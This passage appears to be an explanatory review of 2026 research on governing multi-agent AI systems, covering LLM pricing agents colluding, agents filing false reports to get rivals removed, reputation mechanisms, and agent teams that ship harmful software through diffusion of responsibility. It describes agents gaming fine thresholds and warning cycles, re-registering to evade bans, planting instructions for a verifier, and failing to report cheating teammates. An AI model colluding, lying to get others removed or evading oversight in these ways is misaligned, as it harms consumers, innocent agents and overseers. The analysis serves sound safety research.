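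Written prohibitions do not fail in every market either. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, gave two price-setting sellers running on GPT-5-mini a simple instruction to avoid collusion. Prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, close to the cost of production. The same model's collusion seemed to get worse under the written prohibition in the Cournot market. The difference may arise because a price-setting seller can easily obey by charging less. The Cournot prohibition named specialisation as an offence but also included an instruction for each firm to maximise its own profit, and each firm could make one product more cheaply.

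Other models are harder to instruct. According to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 agents in a price-setting market tended to collude even when their prompts told them not to. Whether a prohibition works seems to depend on the model, the task and the wording. Keppo and colleagues point out that even if a prohibition works, a firm that profits from collusion has little reason to add it to its agent's prompt, and an outsider may be unable to check whether it has. External enforcement does not rely on the firm to instruct its agent.

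### Specialisation without high prices

The Oracle monitors concentration and specialisation, the same two measures that make up the collusion tier. The fall in the tier therefore shows only that the agents did less of what the system penalised. Showing that buyers were better off would require data on prices or total output. Lin and colleagues measured consumer surplus separately for this reason, and found that many models could divide the market but only a few restricted output at buyers' expense.

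The difference matters because firms can specialise and still produce a lot. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention that the agents in the earlier study often settled on allocations of about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. The formulas for price and profit show what this does to the market:

| Output of each firm (cheaper product + other product) | Price | Profit per firm | Collusion tier |
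|---|---|---|---|
| 47 + 27, the competitive benchmark | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 |
| 60 + 0, perfect division | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
| 80 + 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |

The last row counts as severe collusion, even though buyers pay less and the firms earn slightly less than they would under competition. Each product also costs less to make, because the cheaper producer makes nearly all of it. A fine that pushed these firms back to the competitive benchmark would raise prices.

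The profits suggest that something similar happened in many of the ungoverned runs. Two competing firms would earn $2,889 a round between them, and two firms that divided the market perfectly would earn $3,600. Without governance, the firms' combined profit averaged $79,829 a run. One published notice dates from round 25, so that run lasted at least 25 rounds. If all the runs did, the firms earned at most $3,193 a round on average, and so gained less than half of the extra profit available from dividing the market. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the firms earned less than they would have under competition.

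The paper reports a "profit excess" of 26.63 for these runs. This figure matches the profit from a whole run divided by the competitive profit from a single round, minus one, so its large size is little evidence that the firms overcharged. The drop in profit under enforcement is also hard to interpret, because it reflects the fines as well as any change in prices.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* points out that nobody knows the true demand function in a real market, so a regulator cannot calculate the competitive price and compare actual prices with it. This is a reason to use market structure as a proxy. In a simulation, however, the researchers know the competitive price exactly. They could keep the Oracle's proxies for enforcement and use prices to judge whether enforcement helped. They could also run the system on simple programs that always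 produce the competitive quantities and count how many it fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say they set the thresholds to keep false positives low, but they do not report a false positive rate.

Fixed thresholds also give agents a reason to stay just inside them. One condition for recovery is a concentration of at most 0.65. A firm can meet this with 77% of the sales of its cheaper product, compared with 64% at the benchmark. If both firms did so, their specialisation would be about twice the benchmark and the run would still count as strong collusion. Average specialisation under enforcement was only 27% above the benchmark, so most firms did not go this close to the limit.

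Agents could also exploit the timing of warnings, which carry no fine and eventually expire. One firm warned in an early round was due to leave that state in round 11. An agent could divide the market until it received a warning, behave well until the warning expired, and then start again without paying a fine. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list such cycles among the weaknesses that future tests should look for. Their agents saw the notices but not the manifest's exact limits, and had only one run to learn them.

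### Markets with more firms

The experiment covers only markets with two firms, where collusion is usually easiest. Keppo and colleagues varied the number of price-setting sellers, all running on the same open DeepSeek model. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. If this pattern holds more widely, a system of fines may bring little benefit in markets with five or more independent firms.

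It may not hold when firms set quantities. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, found tacit collusion in markets with several firms of different sizes. Small firms produced at or above roughly the competitive level, while medium-sized and large firms held back output and kept prices high. The researchers then made the few largest firms follow a best-response rule, under which a firm produces whatever output would have been most profitable given the latest market results. Prices returned to the competitive level, although the remaining firms still chose their own output. Imposing such a rule is closer to regimentation than to a fine, and it requires a regulator that can dictate how a company's software makes decisions.

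A system of fines would need new thresholds in a larger market. Suppose four equal firms form two pairs, and each pair takes one product. Concentration is 0.5 for both products, below the 0.65 limit, even though neither pair competes with the other. The specialisation measure would still detect this division of the market, but it would also flag a small firm that makes one product because it cannot afford to make two. The Controller could not tell that firm from a member of a cartel.

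## AI agents that report one another

The Oracle could monitor every firm in the Cournot market because each firm produced only a few numbers a round. On a platform where thousands of agents write posts and messages, having a capable model read everything would be expensive. The platform could instead ask agents to report one another's violations and check only what they report. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling such reports, in populations where half of the agents were prone to misbehave.

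### Marketing, chatbots and fishing

They ran three simulations of up to 15 rounds each.

| | Marketing | Chatbot contest | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a post that promotes a product | Answer the same request as a randomly chosen opponent | Take up to 100 fish from a shared lake |
| Reward per round | Votes from 64 simulated users | 1 for winning a vote of five simulated users | The number of fish caught |
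| What an agent sees of the others | The 4, 8 or 16 most popular posts | Its last opponent's answer and a leaderboard | Every agent's last catch |
| Origin of the norms | Meta's advertising policies | OpenAI's usage policies and terms | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |
| Number of agents | 16, 32 or 64 | 16, 32 or 64 | 4 to 20 |

In every round, an agent could also send a private message and file reports, each naming another agent and giving a reason. The only penalty was removal for the rest of the run, which cut the removed agent's later rewards to zero.

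Half of the agents in each population were good and half were bad. In the main experiments, they all ran on versions of Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by finetuning the model (training it further) on bad advice and insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. The good agents in these runs received the same amount of finetuning on good advice and secure code.

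In other runs, the bad agents got their instructions from a prompt. The mildest instruction was to win at all costs, with no mention of reports. A stronger version included a hint that reports could eliminate competitors, and the strongest was an explicit instruction to invent justifications and get rivals removed. The good agents in these runs had a friendly prompt with a request to look for and report violations. With four kinds of bad agent and three environments, there were 12 settings.

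During the run, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, checked the agents' reports about one another. It received the accused agent's actions over the last three rounds and the reason given for the report, but not the accused agent's reasoning. Afterwards, GPT-5 mini reviewed every agent's record, including its reasoning, to determine which agents had actually broken a norm. A plan to deceive customers could therefore count as a violation in the final scoring even if the run-time verifier could not have detected it.

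The scoring model also made mistakes. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of agents, and it missed 20% to 24% of the violators that the other judge found. Some reports scored as false may therefore have been accurate.

### When any report removes its target

The simplest of the five mechanisms, Naive, removes every reported agent immediately. It removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators in the marketing and chatbot simulations with finetuned bad agents. The bad agents broke more norms than the good ones, and a much larger share of their reports were false.

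The marketing agents had a clear motive to report one another. Sixteen of them share at most 64 votes, or four each on average, and if eight disappear the average doubles. Only bad agents linked reporting to this advantage in their written reasoning. One reported a rival because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Their training had not covered reports, and their instructions were to follow the norms.

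Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. In the marketing simulation, false reports increased when they doubled the finetuning data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples. However, not every model reacts to bad training data this way. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) finetuned 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two. The misalignment appeared late in training, so stopping earlier often avoided it.

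In fishing, the finetuned agents' reports were mostly accurate, which Ye and Steinhardt attribute to the agents' interests. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not, but a fishing agent has a particular reason to want greedy ones removed. The lake holds at most 3,000 fish, and the stock grows by at most 225 a round, so twenty agents can each take about 11 fish a round indefinitely. A single agent that takes 100 uses up almost half of that growth, and if all twenty take 100, the lake collapses in the second round of fishing.

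This explanation seems plausible but incomplete. Removing a restrained agent also frees fish, though only about a ninth as many, so a purely selfish agent would still have a reason to report everyone. Accurate reports may have been easier to write in fishing, where every agent could see every catch, than in marketing, where an agent saw only the most popular posts.

In fishing, even prompted agents told only to win filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds, although catches were visible. In the other two environments, the same prompt increased false reports only modestly. Prompted agents there filed false reports at close to the rate of the finetuned agents only when the prompt hinted at using reports as a weapon.

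### Checking reports and punishing reporters

In an obvious improvement, called Checked, the small verifier examines the accused agent, and the system removes that agent only if the verifier finds a clear violation. This protects many innocent agents, but every report requires a check, and an agent whose false report fails can try again in the next round without penalty.

Backfire adds a penalty for the reporter. If the verifier rejects a report, the system removes the agent that filed it. This soon removes agents that flood the platform with false reports, but it also removes honest agents that make a mistake. If the verifier wrongly rejects one accurate report in ten, an honest agent that files one accurate report a round has only a 21% chance of surviving 15 rounds (0.9¹⁵).

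RepVote and EscRepVote keep a record of each agent's past reports instead. In RepVote, an agent with *v* reports that the verifier confirmed and *f* that it rejected has the reputation

ρ = (α + *v*) / (α + β + *v* + *f*).

The constants α and β set a new agent's starting reputation. In the experiment, α = 2 and β = 1, so a new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one. When an agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score. Once the score reaches 2/3, the verifier examines the target. The system then updates the reputation of each agent that contributed and resets the score. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, while an agent with a lower reputation needs other agents to report the target too, or must report it again itself.

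The verifier still makes the final decision, but filtering reports by reputation first can prevent many wrongful removals. Suppose the verifier confirms 80% of accurate reports and 20% of false ones. If it receives 10 accurate and 20 false reports, it removes eight violators and four innocent agents. If the filter blocks 15 of the false reports, the verifier removes the same eight violators but only one innocent agent.

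### Making false reports more expensive

RepVote gives equal weight to valid and false reports, so a bad agent can offset its lies with accurate reports. As long as no more than one report in three is false, its reputation stays at 2/3 or above. Ye and Steinhardt call this reputation laundering. One countermeasure is to count each false report *k* times:

ρ = (α + *v*) / (α + β + *v* + *kf*).

With *k* = 3, the agent has to keep false reports down to one in seven. EscRepVote goes further and makes each false report cost more than the one before:

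ρ = (α + *v*) / (α + β + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

The last two columns are for a reporter that has filed three valid and three false reports. They show how many reports it would need to file against one target to trigger a check, and how many valid reports it would need in total to get back to 2/3.

| Rule | Weight of the three false reports | Reputation | Reports to trigger a check | Valid reports to regain 2/3 |
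|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (RepVote) | 3 | 5/9 = 0.56 | 2 | 6 |
| Asymmetric | 3 × 3 = 9 | 5/15 = 0.33 | 2 | 18 |
| Escalating (EscRepVote) | 3 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 18 | 5/24 = 0.21 | 4 | 36 |

An agent that wants to keep its reputation at 2/3 can file five false reports out of 15 under the symmetric rule, two under the asymmetric rule and one under the escalating rule. Out of 300 reports, it can file 100, 42 and nine false ones, respectively. Ye and Steinhardt analysed the asymmetric rule mathematically but did not run it as a separate mechanism.

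The agents had little chance to respond to these penalties. They read in their instructions that a report might get its target banned, but nothing about reputations or penalties for false reports. Each round's update listed the banned agents but not who had reported them, and reporters never learned whether the verifier had confirmed their reports. The reputation rules therefore worked as filters in this experiment. If a platform published the rules, they might deter false reports, but bad agents could then also calculate how many lies they could get away with.

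### Scores in twelve settings

To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of violators removed (the true positive rate) and the share of compliant agents removed (the false positive rate). A violator is any agent that the scoring model flagged at least once during the run for breaking a norm. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate after each round gives a curve that starts at zero and rises as removals accumulate. Random removals would follow the diagonal. The normalised area under the curve (AUC) is the area under this curve divided by the area under the diagonal up to the same false positive rate.

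Suppose a mechanism removes 60% of violators and 20% of compliant agents, following a straight path. The area under the path is 0.2 × 0.6 / 2 = 0.06, the area under the diagonal is 0.2 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.02, and the score is 0.06 / 0.02 = 3. A score of 1 is no better than chance. The score doesn't show how many violators remain, so a mechanism that removes very few agents can still score high if those agents are violators.

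| Environment and bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot, finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
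| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot, hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing, hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

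EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77. Backfire had the best score in five of the six settings where the prompt encouraged abuse of reports, because false reports were a reliable sign of a bad agent in those settings. But it had the lowest score in the table, 0.72, in the chatbot contest with finetuned agents, where it removed compliant agents faster than violators. RepVote had the highest score, 7.65.

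Backfire's average over the 12 settings is 3.03, slightly above EscRepVote's 2.76. The reason to choose EscRepVote is therefore its consistency, which matters most to an operator who doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect. An operator who expects large numbers of false reports would do better with Backfire.

Small differences in the table mean little. Each score is an average over eight random seeds. In a separate test of the penalty factor *k*, which used four seeds but otherwise the same settings, EscRepVote scored 3.40 instead of 2.76 in marketing with finetuned agents. In that test, *k* = 3 was best in six of nine settings and *k* = 1 was never best. But in the chatbot contest with agents told to win, the scores were 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64 as *k* rose from 1 to 7, which looks more like noise than an effect of the penalty.

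Reputation did not reliably reduce verifier token usage. EscRepVote used fewer tokens than Checked in eight of the 12 settings, but its usage ranged from 63% to 171% of Checked's and averaged 99%. Backfire's ranged from 14% to 197%. Usage was probably high in some settings because mechanisms that protect more agents leave more of them in place to file reports.

A natural compromise would be to remove an agent only when its reputation falls below a low limit such as 0.1, though nobody has tested this here. Under the escalating rule, an agent whose first three reports are all false drops to 0.095 and would be removed. An agent with 20 valid and three rejected reports would have a reputation of 0.54 and stay.

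### Honest mistakes and a fallible verifier

EscRepVote counts a report as false even when an honest reporter misunderstood the norm or the verifier rejected a correct report. A newcomer whose first report is counted as false drops from a reputation of 2/3 to 1/3 and needs six valid reports to recover.

Over long periods, the escalating rule becomes unfair to honest agents. Ye and Steinhardt prove that the reputation of any agent with a constant share of false reports approaches zero, and present this as protection against laundering. But the proof also applies to an honest agent whose reports fail 5% of the time. This agent's reputation falls to 0.68 after 100 reports and to 0.20 after 1,000, whereas RepVote would give it 0.95. The experiment was too short to show the problem. A permanent platform would have to let old mistakes expire, much as firms in the simulated market could recover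 from a fine.

The reputation system also relies on the verifier to determine which reports are true. If a bad agent gets a false report past the verifier, the system removes an innocent agent and raises the liar's reputation. *MiniRep* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in debates between agents. Reputation schemes usually assume that honest behaviour eventually leads to good outcomes, but a fabricated consensus can produce a wrong answer that looks reasonable, and the scheme then rewards the agents behind it.

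Bad agents could also attack the verifier directly, since it reads text they write. A reporter could put an instruction to the verifier in its stated reason, and an accused agent could hide one in its posts. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that they did not test such attacks. Some of their prompts did tell agents to make their reports look reasonable, so the results cover some attempts at persuasion, but a verifier as small as theirs might be easy to manipulate in other ways. They compared the scoring model with a stronger judge but published no similar check of the run-time verifier.

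Agents could also coordinate their reports. The simulations had only a few such attempts, in which bad agents used private messages to ask others to report a third agent, and the mathematical analysis covers only one reporter acting alone. Hiding reporters' judgements from one another may help. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) simulated agents that vote on what to include in a shared knowledge base. Hiding their votes from each other improved precision by more than 8 percentage points, which was more than reputation weighting and discussion achieved together.

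### Agents that change or come back

The simulated agents were either good or bad throughout, but real agents may change their behaviour to suit the rules. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025), a survey, describes "on-off" attacks, in which a participant alternates between good and bad behaviour to keep its standing. EscRepVote limits such attacks but does not rule them out. An agent with 36 valid reports can make three false ones and still trigger a check on its own, and it could save the false reports for its most dangerous competitor.

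An agent can also start misbehaving without any strategic motive, for example after a model update or a misleading message. Its reputation then falls slowly because its old record still counts in its favour. Conversely, an owner might repair a faulty agent, but if the agent has been removed, the repaired version cannot return. Ye and Steinhardt suggest temporary suspensions or limits on how often an agent may act, which would make wrongful penalties less harmful but also weaken the incentive to comply.

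Permanent removal makes mistakes more serious, and guilty agents may be able to evade it. On a platform with free registration, a banned agent can return under a new name, which reputation theorists call whitewashing. Under EscRepVote, a reporter whose reputation score had fallen to 0.21 would return to 2/3 by re-registering and could again trigger checks alone. The simulations could not show this because no new agents joined.

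Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, analyse the problem with an economic model. A good reputation brings an agent more business, which increases both the future income it would lose by cheating and the amount it could steal. The agent stays honest only if that lost income, plus the cost of starting again, exceeds what it could gain by cheating now. This condition may not hold when a new identity is cheap and a new reputation is quick to build. One remedy is a deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct, but this also makes honest work more expensive. Another is to distrust newcomers. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes this distrust as an unavoidable social cost of cheap identities, since it also harms honest newcomers.

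Removing the worst agents can make a population better behaved even if no agent changes its conduct. Ye and Steinhardt measured who was removed but did not test whether the remaining agents became more careful. Other experiments give little reason to assume they would. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had groups of four agents contribute points to a common fund. When agents could pay to fine one another, contributions fell in four of nine models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) likewise found that such fines did not increase cooperation at any model size it tested, although they are known to do so among people. Losing points is a milder threat than removal, so these results are only suggestive.

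### Violations that nobody reports

A reporting mechanism can act only if someone files a report. In early trials of the chatbot contest, agents thought almost entirely about their own answers, and good agents overlooked obvious violations. Ye and Steinhardt then added a reminder to every round, asking each agent to consider whether its last opponent had broken a norm. Reporting was free in the contest, but in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) an agent had to spend its own tokens to punish another, so it could do better by leaving enforcement to others. On a real platform, reporting would take time and computing power, which would give agents a weaker form of the same incentive.

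*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes paying agents a bounty for each report that an overseer confirms. But if the overseer sometimes confirms false reports, an agent could earn bounties by accusing everyone, unless there is also a penalty for reports that the overseer rejects.

Some current models report misconduct reliably without payment. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) placed models in small teams where a scripted teammate falsified or hid a result and asked them to go along with it. To pass, the model had to report the facts to the person responsible for the result. The five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed every time, while GPT-OSS-120B passed only 38% of the tests.

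Models seem to report misconduct less reliably when they only hear about it. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave agents coding tasks that they could not complete honestly and had a scripted teammate announce in the team chat that it had cheated. Two Claude models mentioned the teammate's cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports, but five models from other companies did so in 20% or fewer. Telling the agents that a human auditor read the chat made little difference. The agents' instructions did not ask them to report anyone, so these figures measure unprompted reporting.

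Training can also weaken the habit of reporting. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), agents trained on rewards for the whole group kept refusing to take part in simulated wrongdoing, but they reported it less often as training went on, and in some scenarios reporting never recovered. Tests that measure only refusals would not detect this change. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* covers a real case, the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, and found no evidence so far that any of the agents had tried to report or stop the others.

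Wu and colleagues found that models that did well with one dishonest teammate could fail in larger teams, where they inspected only part of the work and left misconduct unreported.

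## Giving one agent responsibility for safety

Agents can report a colleague only for something the colleague did wrong, but when a team divides up a job, the result may be harmful even if every agent does its own part as instructed. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that built a news recommender. One agent wrote a description that promised to limit misinformation, while another wrote ranking code that put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. Neither had seen the other's work. Of the team's top 50 recommendations, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a recommender that a single agent built.

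Shen and colleagues compared single agents with teams running on the same model in 12 tasks where profit and ethics conflicted. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams served the business goal better but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from lending and noted that its most profitable customers were often poor or from minority groups. A single agent refused to target them and proposed fairer loans. Its proposal scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. A team proposed finding such customers by postcode and preparing paperwork to defend the practice to regulators, and its proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

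Refusals explained only about 22% of the single agents' ethical advantage. Human raters, who did not know which system had written each proposal, also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical. However, the gap did not appear in every model. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5 mini teams often failed to send one another correctly formatted emails.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) returned to these tasks to find out why the gap arises and how to close it.

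### Tasks with conflicting goals

Two of the tasks involve writing software, and the agents had a few hundred labelled examples to work from in each.

| | Sepsis triage | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| What the program does | Decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | Picks 50 articles to recommend |
| Test data | 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis | 90 articles, 45 of them misinformation |
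| Safety goal | Catch at least 95% of sepsis cases | At most 5% misinformation |
| Business goal | Spend at most $1,000 per patient on average | At least 5 million views |
| Safety score | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of recommendations that are not misinformation |

No program can meet both goals in either task. In the sepsis task, treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so a program that stays within budget can treat at most 14 of the 100 patients and must miss at least half of the sepsis cases. A program that treats everyone catches every case but spends $4,000 per patient. A low safety score may therefore reflect a decision to save money rather than bad engineering. In the recommender task, a program that fills its list cannot meet even the safety goal, because only 45 articles are genuine and at least 5 of the 50 recommendations must be misinformation.

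Srinivasan and colleagues take a single agent's choice as the standard and test whether a team makes the same one. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model stays aligned when it works in a team, but it doesn't show that the single agent chose correctly. The sepsis score also doesn't count the harm of needless treatment.

In the other ten tasks, agents write consulting proposals for clients whose requests range from ordinary cost-cutting to predatory lending and evading sanctions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each proposal from 1 to 7 against ethical principles Anthropic published for its models.

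The experiments used five Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five. In the software tasks, a project manager divided the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. The manager could read the shared files but not change them, and the coders could not message one another. Each combination of model and team design had about 30 runs.

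On the sepsis task, the teams' average safety score was 59 percentage points below the single agent's with Mythos Preview, 36 points below with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6. The gap was only 5 points with Opus 4.1 and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On the recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. Operators can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's results on another task. They also can't count on newer models to solve the problem. Shen and colleagues found almost no sepsis gap with Opus 4.5, which is older than the three models with the largest gaps here, although their teams worked differently.

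### Testing, discovering and fixing

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when individuals who would prevent a harm if alone fail to do so in a group. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané studied it in 1968 among bystanders to emergencies. Srinivasan and colleagues suspected that something similar explained their teams' results.

Responsibility for a sepsis program can lapse in two ways. The coders may each test their own part while nobody runs the finished program on patient records, so nobody sees how many cases it misses. Or an agent may see the failure and leave it alone because it lies outside the agent's assigned part. To trace this, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent in a run had

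1. tested the complete program on real data,
2. discovered that it was failing patients, for example by missing most sepsis cases, and
3. tried to fix the problem.

It also recorded whether agents who discovered a failure said that someone else should fix it or argued that it did not need fixing. Sonnet had to support each finding with a verbatim quotation. But it had access to the run's final score, which may have influenced its findings in doubtful cases.

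With no special measures in place, an agent discovered harm in an average of 27% of the teams' sepsis runs. Mythos Preview teams ran tests less often and discovered harm less often than single agents, and when they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. This is partly because agents follow their roles, and a coder assigned one part of a program is supposed to leave the others alone. Strictly checking role compliance could therefore make the problem worse if the coder's role did not include raising concerns about the whole system.

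### Critique, chat, a lead and a document

Srinivasan and colleagues first tried mutual critique, in which each coder had to get its work approved by either a dedicated reviewer, another coder or the manager. In a second version, reviewers also had to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither version reliably closed the gap. Shen and colleagues had already seen reviewers approve work after only running the existing tests. One reviewer approved a strategy that maximised misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

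In the group chat design, all nine agents shared a channel where the manager explained who was doing what and coders could raise problems. In another design, the manager appointed one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished system and free to change any file. In a third, the manager wrote a document of the system's safety requirements before dividing up the job, and every coder received it. The final design had both a safety lead and the requirements document.

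The table shows how many percentage points each design added to the basic team's safety score. For comparison, it also shows the single agent's advantage over that team.

| | Single agent | Group chat | Lead | Document | Lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 84.2 |
| Sepsis, Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 29.0 |
| Sepsis, Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
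| Sepsis, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 19.1 |
| Sepsis, Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | −0.6 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Sepsis, all models | 24.1 | 12.5 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 31.8 |
| Recommender, all models | 12.4 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 8.5 |

The combined sepsis figures come from 1,054 runs across the five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gains are 0.264 for the lead, 0.152 for the document and 0.318 for both. The 84.2-point gain in the first row implies that the basic Mythos Preview team caught fewer than 16% of cases on average, since no program can catch more than 100%.

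Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable choice. On sepsis, this combination matched or beat the single agent with every model except Opus 4.7. On the recommender, it closed about two thirds of the gap, although the lead alone added almost nothing.

Two designs that did not close the gap help explain why having a lead worked for sepsis. In one, every coder was told that it was personally responsible for the system's safety and should fix any problem it saw, whatever its source. This gave eight agents much the same duty as the lead, but it had little effect when they all shared it. In the other, coders had to bring safety concerns to the manager, who could not edit the code. It seems that one agent must have both the duty and the means to act on it.

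The consulting teams had an ethics lead who was outside the normal chain of command and had authority over the other agents. Opus 4.1 teams with an ethics lead scored higher than single agents, and adding a document raised their scores further. Most of the other models had smaller gaps to begin with. A second judge gave very similar scores, but it was also a Claude model and might share the first judge's biases.

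### How the lead and the document raise safety

Srinivasan and colleagues investigated whether the document works in the same way as the lead or does something the lead does not. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step.

Suppose a lead raises the safety score because its presence makes it more likely that someone tests the program and repairs it. Among runs with the same record of testing, discovering and fixing, teams with a lead should then score hardly any better than teams without one. If they still score much better, the lead must also help in some other way. The researchers used regression to make this comparison across all the runs.

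Holding the three behaviours constant shrank the gain from having a lead from 26.4 points to 6.4, so the behaviours accounted for about 76% of that gain. The gain from the document fell only from 15.2 points to 14.4, so they accounted for about 6% of it. Teams with a document did not test the finished program more often. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document instead made coders more cautious in writing their own parts, for example by treating patients in doubtful cases.

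Using both the lead and the document makes sense if they work in different ways. Their combined gain was 31.8 points, less than the 41.6-point sum of their separate gains. One likely reason is that 31% of sepsis runs had a perfect safety score, which left those programs no room to improve.

In the same regression, testing is associated with a score 9.6 points higher, discovering harm with a score 17.6 points lower, and trying to fix it with a score 35.8 points higher. A run with all three behaviours therefore scores about 28 points more than a run with none, while a run in which agents test the program and find a failure but do not try to fix it scores 8 points less. The estimate for discovering harm is probably negative because agents mostly find serious failures in bad programs.

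The 76% is less certain than the 26.4-point gain. The researchers assigned the team designs at random, so the design caused the gain. But they only observed the three behaviours. If agents in some runs happened to be more careful, they might have both tested more and written better code, and the analysis would overstate the effect of testing.

On the recommender, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that share was not statistically significant. Agents in the basic teams discovered harm in just 7% of their recommender runs. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a well-supported explanation for the sepsis gap but a weak one for the recommender gap.

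### Why group chat helped only some teams

Group chat added 12.5 points on the sepsis task, and about 74% of that gain came through testing, discovering and fixing. Srinivasan and colleagues still call chat unreliable, which fits the results because most of the gain came from one model. With Mythos Preview, chat added 54.2 points and closed most of the gap. The average gain for the other four models was about 5 points, and teams using Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with chat than without it. The combined gain was also not statistically significant.

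The two judgements also use different standards. The mediation analysis compares the chat teams with the basic team, so closing part of the gap counts as success. The overall verdict depends on whether a team reaches the single agent's level with each model. With Opus 4.7, chat added 15.9 points, which was a success by the first standard but not the second, because the single agent's advantage was 35.7 points. On the recommender, chat closed about a third of the gap.

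A chat gives agents a place to raise a problem but does not settle who should deal with it. Mythos Preview agents apparently settled this among themselves, while agents on the other models mostly did not. Models from other companies might behave differently. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) told models that two peers had agreed on an answer that was in fact wrong. GPT-5.4's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the wrong consensus. But a model that resists a wrong consensus may still not take responsibility for a problem, and Sonnet 4.6 teams still had a gap of about 14 points on the recommender.

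### A duty without sanctions

Appointing a safety lead creates a role requirement, and the document states a norm. Run-time enforcement begins only when the lead runs the finished program, finds that it misses too many cases and changes the code. The lead undoes the damage, much as a system might cancel a throw of the die after it comes up six. Nothing blocked the mistake beforehand, and the coder who wrote the faulty part pays no fine. The repair works as long as the lead makes it before anyone uses the program on patients.

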